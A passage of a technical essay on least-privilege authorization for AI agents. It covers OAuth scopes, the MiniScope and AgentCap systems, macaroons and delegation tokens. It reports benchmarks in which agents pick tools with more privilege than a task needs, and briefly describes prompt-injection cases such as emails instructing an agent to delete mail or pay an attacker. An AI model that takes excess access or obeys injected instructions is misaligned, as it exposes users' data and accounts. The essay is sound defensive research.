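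A filter of this kind could restrict Alice's agent by sender, date, recipient and number of messages without any change at Google. It could not reliably pick out urgent messages because, unlike flight confirmations, they have no common pattern. It would also stop working whenever her laptop was closed. Li, Tian and Jin found that OAuthHub could support all but six of 218 apps. Those six had to react promptly to other people's actions, as would an agent that answers urgent mail when it arrives. The hub also still holds a token for the whole mailbox, so an agent with unrestricted use of the same computer might find a way around the filter.

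Microsoft 365 offers better evidence of how much an app's permissions depend on its developer. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, found more than 8,000 apps for it, but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Some of the rest request no permissions. For many others, an administrator cannot see the list without installing the app. The 1,069 apps requested between 1 and 32 permissions each. Almost 40% of the AI translation apps requested a single permission, while others that do similar work requested 10 to 20.

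Longo and colleagues sorted the apps into 24 topics based on their descriptions and used three statistical methods to find apps whose permissions were unusual for their topic. All three flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%. Officely, which employees use to book desks, had permission to delete any chat message in the organisation. Vacation Tracker could change every employee's calendar and also requested control of mailbox settings. The researchers think a holiday planner doesn't need those settings, but the settings include the out-of-office reply, which the app may have had a good reason to change. If so, it had to request control of all the mailbox settings to change that one.

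An unusual set of permissions isn't necessarily excessive. The methods did not flag two notification apps that read conversations in Teams, Microsoft's chat service, because many notification apps do the same. They did flag apps with the narrowest permissions available, which cover a single team or chat, because few developers use them. Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged apps by hand and report that six held permissions that seemed excessive, although their descriptions support this for only four. The 13% is best treated as a list of apps for an administrator to check.

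### Why services keep scopes coarse

One practical reason services don't divide their permissions further is that existing programs depend on what a scope allows. To remove a single power from `Mail.ReadWrite`, Microsoft had to create new permissions and give developers nine months' notice, and apps that rewrite messages will stop working unless they have one of the new permissions. Office 365 for IT Pros advises administrators to find every app that holds the old permission and ask why. A reader of the article commented that vendors would probably just tell customers to approve everything. Adding a narrower scope is less disruptive. Google, for instance, added one to Calendar that reveals only whether the user is free or busy. But existing apps keep their broad access unless their developers switch.

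Apps also need very different parts of a mailbox. Li, Tian and Jin mention one app that collects receipts and another that collects travel bookings, while Alice's agent needs whatever is urgent this morning. If a service defined a scope for each need, it would soon have thousands of scopes, and developers would have to learn them all. The apps that Longo and colleagues studied already use more than 300 distinct permissions.

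Most people can understand "read your mail" on a consent screen and refuse it if it seems too much, but they may approve a page of conditions without reading it. The OAuthHub survey gives some evidence that detail need not confuse people. Between 87% and 97% of participants correctly identified what the narrower requests allowed, compared with 91% to 97% for the usual ones. But each request came from one app with one clear purpose, and an agent that does many jobs would need a much longer screen.

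Coarse scopes are also dependable, because a server can always distinguish a call that reads a message from one that sends it. Classifying a message as urgent is less reliable. Administrators can also list the apps that hold `Mail.Read` and know what each can do. Finer controls create more opportunities for error, as with the overlapping permissions in Exchange and Entra.

These are good arguments against a scope for urgency or purpose, but they are much weaker against limits on the sender, recipient, date, label or number of messages, which a mail server can check as reliably as it checks the operation. One permission with fields to fill in could cover all these limits, so they would not require thousands of scopes. Microsoft already does something similar in SharePoint, its service for shared files and lists, where a company can give an app access to selected items in a list. OAuth now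 also has a format for requests that carry such details, but a mail service would have to change its servers to accept them.

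## Whether a task has one smallest sufficient permission

Google's advice to choose the narrowest possible scope assumes that one suitable scope is narrower than all the others. Least privilege usually depends on the same assumption. In October 2026, Xu tested this assumption on the tables in which Microsoft and Google publish what each permission authorises. About 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google ones had no single smallest sufficient grant.

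### How to compare two grants

Xu counts a scope *s* as no larger than a scope *t* when *t* authorises everything that *s* does, written M(*s*) ⊆ M(*t*). Likewise, a grant *F* is no larger than a grant *G* when the footprint of *F* lies inside that of *G*, written A(*F*) ⊆ A(*G*). Nobody has to decide which operations are dangerous to use this rule, but it doesn't rank every pair. Two grants are incomparable if each authorises something that the other doesn't. A set of grants in which every pair is incomparable is called an antichain.

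A grant is sufficient if its footprint covers the task. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. A task has a unique minimum when all its minimal grants share a single footprint.

Suppose a mail service offers three invented scopes:

- M(`reader`) = {read}
- M(`mailbox`) = {read, send, delete}
- M(`assistant`) = {read, send, see calendar}

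The task is to read a message and answer it, so *T* = {read, send}. The possible grants are as follows.

| Grant | Footprint | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reader` | read | No | No |
| `mailbox`, with or without `reader` | read, send, delete | Yes | Yes |
| `assistant`, with or without `reader` | read, send, see calendar | Yes | Yes |
| `mailbox` and `assistant`, with or without `reader` | read, send, delete, see calendar | Yes | No |

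The footprints of `mailbox` and `assistant` are both minimal, and neither contains the other, so the task has no single smallest sufficient grant. Counting operations doesn't help, because each authorises three. An employer who worries about losing mail would choose `assistant`, and one who wants to keep calendars private would choose `mailbox`. If the task were only to read, `reader` would be the smallest sufficient grant, because both other scopes contain it.

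### What the published tables contain

Google's tables cover 23,852 methods, or operations that a program can call. For each method, they list the scopes that would each authorise it on their own. Almost half of the methods have more than one such scope. Microsoft's table for Graph contains 22,305 endpoint bindings, which link permissions to the addresses that programs call.

Xu also had to define the tasks, because no public record shows what agents do at work. A Google task was all the methods for one kind of resource, such as draft emails. A Graph task was the endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts. For each task, a program found every minimal sufficient grant.

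| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Share with no unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated permissions for work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application permissions | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated permissions for personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, resource tasks | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Google's lower rate is consistent with its more finely divided scopes. For work accounts on Graph, when a task had a set of several minimal grants, the widest typically reached 3.6 times as many endpoints as the narrowest. In 27.5% of these sets, it reached more than ten times as many. For example, one minimal grant for editing a message in a Teams channel authorises 6 operations, while another authorises 265.

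These rates describe the tables, not how often an agent faces this choice in its work. An agent that answers mail constantly repeats a few operations on messages, and if those have a unique minimum, it may never face the choice. But even small tasks can lack one. When Xu drew two Google methods at random from the same service, 4.0% of the resulting tasks had no unique minimum.

Some of the choices are also easy. Suppose a program with application permissions has to list and create the records that let apps act for users. It could use `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Both are minimal because the 355 endpoints don't include all of the 11. Most administrators would surely prefer the permission that reaches 11.

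Microsoft assigns nearly every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but both of these are at level 4, so the ratings would not help them. Xu rated each grant by the highest level it contained and found that 67.4% of incomparable pairs tied for work accounts and 74.4% for applications. About 61% of the pairs in which one grant strictly contained the other also tied, so the scale is too coarse to separate most pairs of grants, whether or not they are comparable.

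### When measures of risk disagree

A company could break these ties by choosing the grant that seems less risky. Xu tried four measures of risk: how many operations a grant authorises, how many of those change something, how many services it reaches, and whether it includes administrative functions. But two of the measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the incomparable Google pairs. The figure for Graph was 23.4% for work accounts and 15.7% for applications.

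One of these conflicts arises in managing app registrations, the entries that identify apps in a company's directory. The single permission `Application.ReadWrite.All` reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which can make changes. The alternative is a pair of permissions, `AppRegistration.Create` and `Directory.Read.All`, which together reach 297 endpoints, only 20 of which can make changes. An administrator who fears sabotage has reason to choose the pair, while one who fears leaks may prefer the single permission because it reaches less of the directory.

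In the remaining pairs, which make up more than 70% of those from Google and from each of the two main Graph modes, one grant is at least as small as the other on all four measures. A company that accepts these measures would therefore have a reasonable preference between the two grants in most cases that containment leaves undecided.

### MiniScope and the computed minimum

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built *MiniScope*, a system that computes the least permission each request needs and asks the user to approve it. The agent starts with no permissions. MiniScope sits between the agent and the services and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent. It handles each request in four steps.

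1. The agent turns the request into a plan, which is a list of tool calls.
2. A solver looks up the scopes that authorise each call and finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
3. If the agent lacks any of these scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always, or can refuse.
4. MiniScope checks every call against the approved scopes and adds the real credentials only to calls that pass.

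In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to request full access to Gmail. The user, who only wanted a reply, then has a chance to notice and refuse.

The solver uses the same containment order as Xu, which Zhu and colleagues reconstruct from the services' documentation. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always give the best total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, scopes on different branches of the order can authorise the same method for 24 of the 37 methods. The solver therefore considers the whole plan together. Let *x*(*s*) be 1 if it selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't. It minimises

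Σ cost(*s*) · *x*(*s*)

on the condition that at least one selected scope authorises each call. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises. This is an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly at this size.

Adding up the costs can make the solver select a broad scope when narrower ones would suffice. Suppose one scope authorises {list, read, send}, another {list, read, move}, and a third {list, read, send, move, delete}, and the task is to send one message and move another. The two narrow scopes together authorise four operations, but their costs add up to six because the sum counts listing and reading twice. The broad scope has a cost of five, so the solver selects it, and the agent also gets permission to delete. This result isn't even minimal in Xu's sense. Counting each operation once would prevent this, and Zhu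 and colleagues say that developers can substitute another cost rule.

Ranking scopes by the number of methods they authorise also ignores how much data each method can reach. Google Calendar has one scope for reading all events and another for reading events on public calendars. Zhu and colleagues found that the public one authorises more methods, so their order ranks it as broader. For a task that either scope covers, the solver would favour the one that also exposes private events.

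When there are several minimal grants, the cost rule picks one without the user learning that there was a choice. For the app registrations, it would pick `Application.ReadWrite.All` because 243 is less than 297, even though the alternative allows far fewer changes.

The researchers tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack, using requests written by a language model. They compared the solver with language models that were given the plan and the table of scopes and asked to name the least permission. Commercial models from 2025 matched the solver in 70 to 83% of cases, and open models in 20 to 34%. The models did worst on services with deeply nested scopes and on plans that covered several applications. But the test marked any sufficient answer with a higher privilege score than the solver's as over-privileged, so a model that chose a different minimal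 grant could be marked wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to check ChatGPT's and Claude's connections to other services. They compared the permissions each connection requested with the actions it offered, and found six connections that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete mail, although ChatGPT presented it as read-only.

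MiniScope made the agent only 1 to 6% slower, not counting the time users take to answer its confirmation prompts. To estimate how often these prompts would interrupt users, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests with several types of user. Between 18 and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. No real people took part, so the simulation can't show whether people would read the prompts.

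MiniScope does not check how the agent uses a scope once the user has approved it. Zhu and colleagues chose this level of detail to avoid overwhelming users with questions, and suggest that a later version could also check arguments such as the recipient.

### Benchmarks that assume a minimum

Several groups have tested whether agents keep to the least privilege on their own. The testers can mark an agent's choice as excessive only if they know the smallest permission that would have been enough.

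*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on email, online shopping and file tasks. It placed tools and skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task, on a five-level scale of privilege from observation to bulk or administrative control. The models saw ordinary descriptions but not the levels, and were not told to keep their privileges low. When choosing a skill, they failed on 35.5 to 52.7% of requests, almost always by choosing one with more privilege than necessary. When choosing tools for an assigned skill, they failed on 45.2 to 66.6%. When requests made the necessary authority fairly explicit, the failure rate for skills fell to between 3.3 and 16.7%.

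FORTIS arranges its skills so that each request has one lowest-level answer. For tools, it counts any choice outside the reference set as excessive, even if the extra tool's level is no higher than those in the set. Some of the choices it counts as failures may therefore be alternative solutions. When reviewers checked 200 labels, they disagreed on seven, mostly over whether one coarse tool or several fine ones was the true minimum. Xu found the same kind of ambiguity between coarse and fine permissions in the real tables.

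ToolPrivBench (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026, *When Lower Privileges Suffice*) gives an agent six tools in each of 544 scenarios. Three have lower privileges, three have higher ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The researchers also made lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, to see whether the agent would try another lower-privilege tool or switch to a higher-privilege one. Six of eleven models used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two.

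Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the scenarios with each tool's privilege stated in its description. This reduced the choice of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not. On most models, the main effect was that agents tried the ordinary tools before moving to a stronger one. When agents were also told to use the least privilege, they more often avoided the stronger tool altogether.

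Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, asked models to write permissions instead of choosing tools. For each of the 120 command-line tasks in their benchmark, AuthBench, a model has to specify which files an agent may read, change or execute. Models often left out files that the task required and also granted access to others it didn't need. More time to reason did not correct this, but results improved when a model first listed everything the task might need and then reviewed each entry. According to Xu, Yan and colleagues accept that a task may not have a single right boundary, because different agents may complete it by different routes. Xu's result is stronger, because even a fixed route may have no single smallest sufficient permission.

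These tests exclude doubtful cases. ToolPrivBench's reviewers, for example, discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous, because marking a model wrong there would have been unfair. The scores therefore measure whether a model avoids clearly excessive access, but not which access it would choose when several minimal grants exist.

Xu tested that choice with six frontier models from different companies. In one experiment, each model saw 285 Graph tasks, each with a list of sufficient grants, some minimal and others strictly larger. The model had to choose the grant that gave the least additional authority. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. They chose the one with the fewest operations in 74.1%, and one that was smallest by all four measures of risk in 66.7%. In 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list was smaller than the chosen one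 by at least one measure and no larger by any, so a difference in priorities among the measures can't justify those choices.

The 99% is consistent with the high failure rates in FORTIS. Xu's models had an explicit instruction, and every grant on the list was sufficient, so they did not have to work out what the task required. No broader option offered a more convenient way to do the task, either. A deployed agent often has to write its own request, so it could also ask for too little or name a scope that doesn't exist.

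In another experiment, models chose among only minimal grants and saw only each grant's name, which is often all an agent has when it requests access. They chose the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant authorised. Much of the problem therefore seems to be missing information, which a service or an agent's software could supply from the published tables.

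### What remains of least privilege

However risk is measured, least privilege still rules out any grant that contains a smaller sufficient one. In the toy example, an agent should never hold both `mailbox` and `assistant`, because either one is sufficient. Similarly, ChatGPT's Gmail connection did not need permission to delete mail in order to read it.

Agents can also still acquire permissions as they go. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's services. Of those in which the agent chose the narrowest scope at each step, at least 98.8% ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow. Microsoft's table did not have the structure for the same test.

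The principle does not determine which of two minimal grants is better when one exposes more data and the other allows more changes. Someone has to decide which harm matters more, and a company could do this in advance. For example, it might prefer read access for agents that handle mail from strangers, who could trick the agent into making changes. A solver could then apply that preference. Xu also recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

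Services could remove many of these choices by adding new permissions. If two footprints are both sufficient, everything the task needs lies in their overlap, so a permission for exactly that overlap would be smaller than either. In the toy example, it would authorise {read, send}. An intermediate permission within an existing area could resolve between 41.3% and 66.9% of the incomparable pairs. Most of the rest involved different sets of services, and a permission to fit them would have to span areas that the company keeps separate.

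So the problem arises because programs have to choose from a fixed list of permissions. If a program could request exactly the set *T*, that request would lie inside every other sufficient grant, and there would always be one smallest sufficient grant. Suppose Alice's agent has to read one client's message from this morning. Access to that client's mail from the past year would be enough, and so would access to everyone's mail from today, but neither grant contains the other. Access to that client's mail from today lies inside both, but a service can offer it only if its permissions have fields for the sender and the date.

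## Permissions that carry details, from OAuth to capability grants

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) gave OAuth a standard format for permissions that carry details. Instead of a scope name, a program can send a list of objects, called `authorization_details`. In the main example, a program asks to pay 123.50 euros to Merchant A. The object gives the amount, currency, and the merchant's name and account, so the user can see what she is agreeing to and the bank can refuse any other payment.

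### Alice's request with fields

Each object must have a `type`, which identifies a kind of resource and determines what else the object may contain. The standard defines five optional fields that many services could share: `locations`, `actions`, `datatypes`, `identifier` (for one particular resource) and `privileges`. A service can add its own fields, and it sets which values each field accepts and what they mean.

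A request for Alice's agent might look like this:

```
[
  {
    "type": "mail_messages",
    "identifier": "alice-inbox",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "status": "unread",
    "received_since": "2026-12-04"
  },
  {
    "type": "mail_messages",
    "identifier": "alice-inbox",
    "actions": ["reply"],
    "recipients": "colleagues",
    "replies_per_message": 1,
    "urgency": "high"
  }
]
```

An object requests every combination of the values it lists. For example, an object that lists the actions read and write and the data types contacts and photos requests permission to read and write both types. Separate objects avoid this, so Alice's agent can have one set of limits for reading and another for replying.

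Gmail and Microsoft 365 define no such type, so neither could grant this request. Their existing permissions cover only a little of it.

| Part of the request | Closest control in Gmail or Microsoft 365 | Could a mail server check it? |
|---|---|---|
| `identifier` | Access to the user's own mailbox, or an Exchange role for chosen mailboxes | Yes |
| `actions`: read | `gmail.readonly` or `Mail.Read` | Yes |
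| `actions`: reply | None, because permission to send covers any message | Yes |
| `status` | None | Yes |
| `received_since` | None | Yes |
| `recipients` | None | Yes, against the staff directory |
| `replies_per_message` | None | Yes, with a count of earlier replies |
| `urgency` | None | Not reliably |

If a mail service did define the type, the request would go through five steps.

1. The agent's software sends the objects to the authorization server.
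2. The server rejects the request if it contains an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value, or if a required field is missing.
3. The consent screen shows Alice the details, and she agrees to all or part of them.
4. The server issues a token. It either writes the approved details into the token or lets the mail server look them up.
5. The mail server compares each call with the approved details.

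The second step stops a developer from making up a `recipients` field that the service doesn't support. If the server skipped unfamiliar fields, Alice might approve a limit that nobody enforces.

The server can also fill in details during the third step. In one of the standard's examples, a program asks to read a medical record without knowing its identifier, the user picks the record, and the server adds the identifier to the grant. Alice could likewise tick the messages she considers urgent, which would replace the unreliable `urgency` field with a list of messages. Any server can check such a list, but Alice would have done much of the sorting herself.

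Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no general way to tell whether one request covers more than another. One service may treat write access as including read access, and another may not, so each type needs its own rules for comparison. A solver like MiniScope relies on information about which permissions include others, so it would need those rules for every type.

Banks are particularly interested in the format because they already handle the amount and payee of a payment as data. In *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi (2026), of Raiffeisen Bank International, points out that the standard gives servers no way to publish a description of their types, so developers have to learn the fields through separate agreements with each service. Zehavi proposes a format for such descriptions. An agent that connects to many services would need something like it.

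Agent payments outside OAuth are also moving toward permissions that carry details. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's authorisation is a signed mandate, and a cryptographic digest ties it to the contents of one transaction, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). In *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) call for permissions as narrow as "payment of $1000 to Hotel X on Date Y", with tokens that expire within five minutes. A single approval could cover the hotel, flight and taxi for one trip, to spare the user repeated prompts.

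Mail services have less reason to hurry. They would have to make the change and, as Li, Tian and Jin note, give existing apps long transition periods, while users of other companies' agents would get most of the benefit.

### Grants that the holder can narrow

With OAuth, Alice's software has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. In many systems that use capabilities, the unforgeable tickets Hardy recommended after the billing accident, a holder can make a weaker copy of a ticket without asking a server, then pass it on. Making the weaker copy is called attenuation.

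Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed a capability of this kind for web services in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon is a token that carries a list of restrictions, called caveats. Anyone holding the token can add caveats, but nobody can remove them. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a standard function that computes a short digest from a key and a message. Nobody can compute the digest without the key or recover the key from the digest.

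Suppose a mail service issues a macaroon for Alice's whole mailbox. It contains a random identifier, *n*, and a signature made with a key, *K*, that only the service knows. Her software then adds three caveats, each time using the old signature as the key for the new one.

| Caveat added | New signature |
|---|---|
| None | *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*) |
| The action is read or reply | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "action is read or reply") |
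| The recipient is a colleague | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "recipient is a colleague") |
| The time is before noon | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "time is before noon") |

The agent receives *n*, the three caveats and *s*₃. To remove the noon limit, it would need *s*₂, which it can't compute from *s*₃. When the agent makes a call, the mail service recomputes the chain from *K*, checks that it ends in *s*₃, and then tests every caveat against the call. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the first agent can add a caveat such as "message 4071 only" without contacting Alice or the service.

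A third-party caveat requires proof from another party. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a photo that only members of a group may open, where an unrelated service keeps the membership list. Summer Yue's rule about deletion could be written this way. Her agent's macaroon could permit a deletion only with proof from an approval service that she had agreed to delete that particular message.

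A macaroon has to be narrowed outside the agent. If the agent's process holds the macaroon for the whole mailbox, a misled model may use it instead of the narrower one. The mail service evaluates the caveats, so it also has to support each one. A caveat about colleagues therefore requires the same work from the service as a `recipients` field in OAuth. Caveats also lack a common vocabulary. Madden (2024) shows that standard OAuth fields such as scope and expiry time can serve as caveats, but lists the lack of any standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

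Macaroons can also be stolen, and whoever holds one can use it, as with most OAuth tokens. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares such tokens to cash. OAuth has one way to tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a thief would need the key as well. Its working group discussed another in September 2026. Macaroons can reduce the risk with caveats that limit use to one device or a few seconds. None of these protections helps if the rightful holder is an agent following an attacker's instructions.

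### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies capabilities to individual tool calls. The system, AgentCap, sits between the agent and its MCP tools. The agent proposes a call, a policy engine checks it and issues a token that lasts for seconds, and a gateway verifies the token before passing the call to the tool. The services behind the tools need no changes.

A developer writes the policy as a set of grants. The researchers' example for sending money contains these fields, among others:

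| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `action`, `resource` | write, bank transfers | Names the operation and what it acts on |
| `intent` | pay a bill or send a payment | Lists the purposes the agent may declare |
| `requires` | get balance | The agent must already hold a token for checking the balance |
| `ttl` | 30 seconds | The token then expires |
| `budget` | 1 | The token covers one call |
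| `bound_params` | recipient | The recipient must come from a trusted source |
| `trust` | at least 0.8 | The agent's record must be good enough |

The policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold. The agent must not be in a sandbox, must have a high enough trust score, and must hold any prerequisite tokens. The tool must be in the catalogue, the protected arguments must come from acceptable sources, and the declared intent must be on the grant's list. Finally, the new token must not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a channel to the outside.

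The rule about recipients restricts where the recipient's details can come from, rather than fixing the recipient in advance. The developer marks the user's instruction and certain data fields as trusted, and free text from messages or documents as untrusted. AgentCap records where each value came from. If an account number appears only in untrusted text, the agent can't pay money into that account, but if the user also typed the number, the payment can go ahead.

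An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session. If the parent token covers action *a* on resource *r*, with a budget of *b* calls, an expiry time *e* and *d* further handovers, the child token must satisfy

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

The second agent therefore never gets more calls or more time than the first. But the resource has to stay the same, so an agent with a token for Alice's mailbox can't hand over access to just one thread, which a macaroon would allow.

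Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated tasks in which tool results contain malicious instructions. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The researchers ran each case with and without AgentCap and recorded how often the attacker's action succeeded and how often the agent still completed the user's task.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with |
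|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced the task completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. The checks took less than a fifth of a millisecond. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o targeted only the agent's reply to the user, so there was no tool call to block. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or a data field that nobody had labelled.

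The researchers also ran Progent, in which a model writes a policy for each task, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Progent stopped about as many attacks, but agents completed only 59.64% of tasks under attack. Its policies often limited an argument to values the model had foreseen, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. Checking where a value came from seems to block fewer legitimate calls than listing the permitted values.

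These reductions are large, but the test conditions were favourable. Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy from the tools and the descriptions of the users' tasks, and froze it before the test. A company's developer would have to write the policy before knowing what Alice will ask. Each result also comes from a single run, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. The researchers leave adaptive attacks to future work.

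Policies of this kind are easy to get wrong. AgentCap includes a program that checks policies before use. In a customer service policy, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the prerequisite for deletion conflicted with a forbidden combination. The trust score can also cause trouble. An agent starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7, while a normal call closes only 1% of the gap to 1. Under the grant above, a single refusal would lower a new agent's score to 0.56 and block new payments until the agent had made 79 normal calls.

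Alice's request fits AgentCap less well than a payment does. The budget applies to each token, and none of the seven conditions counts earlier tokens, so an agent could obtain a second token and answer the same message twice. Alice also doesn't name the people she wants answered, since their addresses are in the messages. If the policy treats the sender's address as untrusted, the agent can't reply to anyone, but if it treats the address as trusted, the agent may reply to any outsider who writes to Alice.

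### What a declared intent adds

The model fills in the intent field, so one could object that the field restricts nothing. An agent acting on an instruction in a malicious email can declare that it is paying a bill, and the policy engine will find "pay a bill" on the list. Suresh and Gao agree that the declaration is "not a trusted assertion of benign behavior".

They reply that the field ties a token to one purpose, so the agent can't obtain it for one declared purpose and use it for another. This matters only if different purposes give the agent different rights. In the grant for sending money, paying a bill and sending a payment give the agent the same powers, so falsely declaring one instead of the other changes nothing. If a mail policy let an agent that declares "reply" write only to the sender, and required Alice's approval for "forward", a false declaration would gain the agent much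 less.

The declaration also goes into the log. This doesn't prevent accidents, but after one, an investigator can compare the declaration with what the agent did.

Suresh and Gao also defend AgentCap by arguing that it doesn't rely on the declared intent alone. In their example of a malicious payment, the intent is valid, but the call fails because the recipient appears only in untrusted text. This is persuasive, but it was the recipient check that stopped the payment. The benchmark results don't show how many attacks the intent field stopped by itself.

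For some tasks, a user can express their whole intent in fields that a service can check. A payment mandate, for example, can specify the hotel, the amount and the date, and a separate statement of purpose would add little. The instruction "Answer what is urgent" can't be broken down into such fields, so a mail service could store it but not enforce it.

Sending the purpose to every service also reduces privacy. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. The airline needs the dates and perhaps the seating requirements, but a full statement of intent would also tell it about her condition, the interview and her wish to keep it from her employer.

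### Naming the agent as well as the user

Grok Bot and Kiro both worked under a person's identity, so the services could not set a limit for the agent alone. *AI Identity* (2026) traces this to OAuth's assumptions that a person is present to consent and that one program calls one service. Without changes, an agent often replays its user's token, and the service can't tell the agent from the user.

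*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token that refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and when that permission expires. A service that receives all three can verify that the user authorised this particular agent, and it can apply a stricter rule to the agent than to the user.

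South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and accounts, from limits on tasks, such as drafting a report. They recommend enforcing resource limits, which a server can check reliably, and treating task descriptions as guidance. In their example, a user writes that the agent may work in the directories for "projectAlpha" but not in the financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal rule, and the user reviews it. South and colleagues leave testing how accurate these translations are to later work, and warn that users may miss subtle errors. In Alice's case, the delegation token could confine the agent to her inbox, but "urgent" would remain guidance.

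Naming the user and the agent would not have kept Mac's balances private, because their privacy depended on who could read the channel. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, describes a similar case in its 2025 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. A chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a group chat. It can see salaries because she can, but most people in the chat can't. A safe answer would use only information that every member may see, and agents have no standard way to work out what that is.

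Delegation also becomes harder to control when an agent acquires new resources during a task. A permitted call may return a resource that nobody had in mind when writing the grant, such as a link to a shared folder. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) argues that existing controls decide whether the call may run, and that a separate decision should determine whether the agent may use what the call returns.

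### Standards under discussion

The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, has received several proposals for agents. Anyone can submit a draft, and most drafts have no official standing. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has advanced further than most. The July draft, by engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other companies, explains how to apply existing standards to agents without defining a new protocol. A working group on software identity adopted it, and a successor called AIMS replaced it in September.

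Flanagan's *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) describes two other proposals, both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. Flanagan treats an agent's intent and constraints as a separate problem from its identity and asks how to represent them for the parties that need them.

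*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that act under their own identity. A service would agree once to trust the platform that hosts the agents. Each new agent could then obtain a token without an administrator setting it up, and the service's own policy would determine what the agent could access. The draft, which engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI helped write, leaves out access on behalf of a user, so it doesn't cover Alice's case.

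MCP uses OAuth to control access to tools. Its November 2025 rules require a check that each token is meant for the server that receives it, but Suresh and Gao note that the rules set no standard for the intent of a call or the source of its arguments. The July 2026 version made six further changes, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes as clarifying which clients and servers trust each other. Developers who want an MCP server to limit recipients still have to devise their own rule.

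## Conseca and ToolFence, which write a policy for each task

A developer has to write AgentCap's rules before knowing what Alice will ask for. Tsai and Bagdasarian, both at Google, built a prototype called Conseca in which a language model instead writes a new policy when each request arrives. An ordinary program then checks the agent's calls against that policy.

### How Conseca works

Conseca handles a request in four steps.

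1. The policy-writing model receives Alice's request, the documentation of the agent's tools and some trusted context, meaning information that the developer believes an attacker can't alter. In the prototype, this includes usernames, email addresses, mail categories, the names of files and folders, and the date and time. It does not include the text of emails.
2. The model, which also sees a few example policies, writes an entry for each operation. The entry states whether the agent may use the operation for this task, what the arguments must look like, and why.
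3. The agent starts work. It can read anything it needs, including strangers' emails, and proposes one call at a time.
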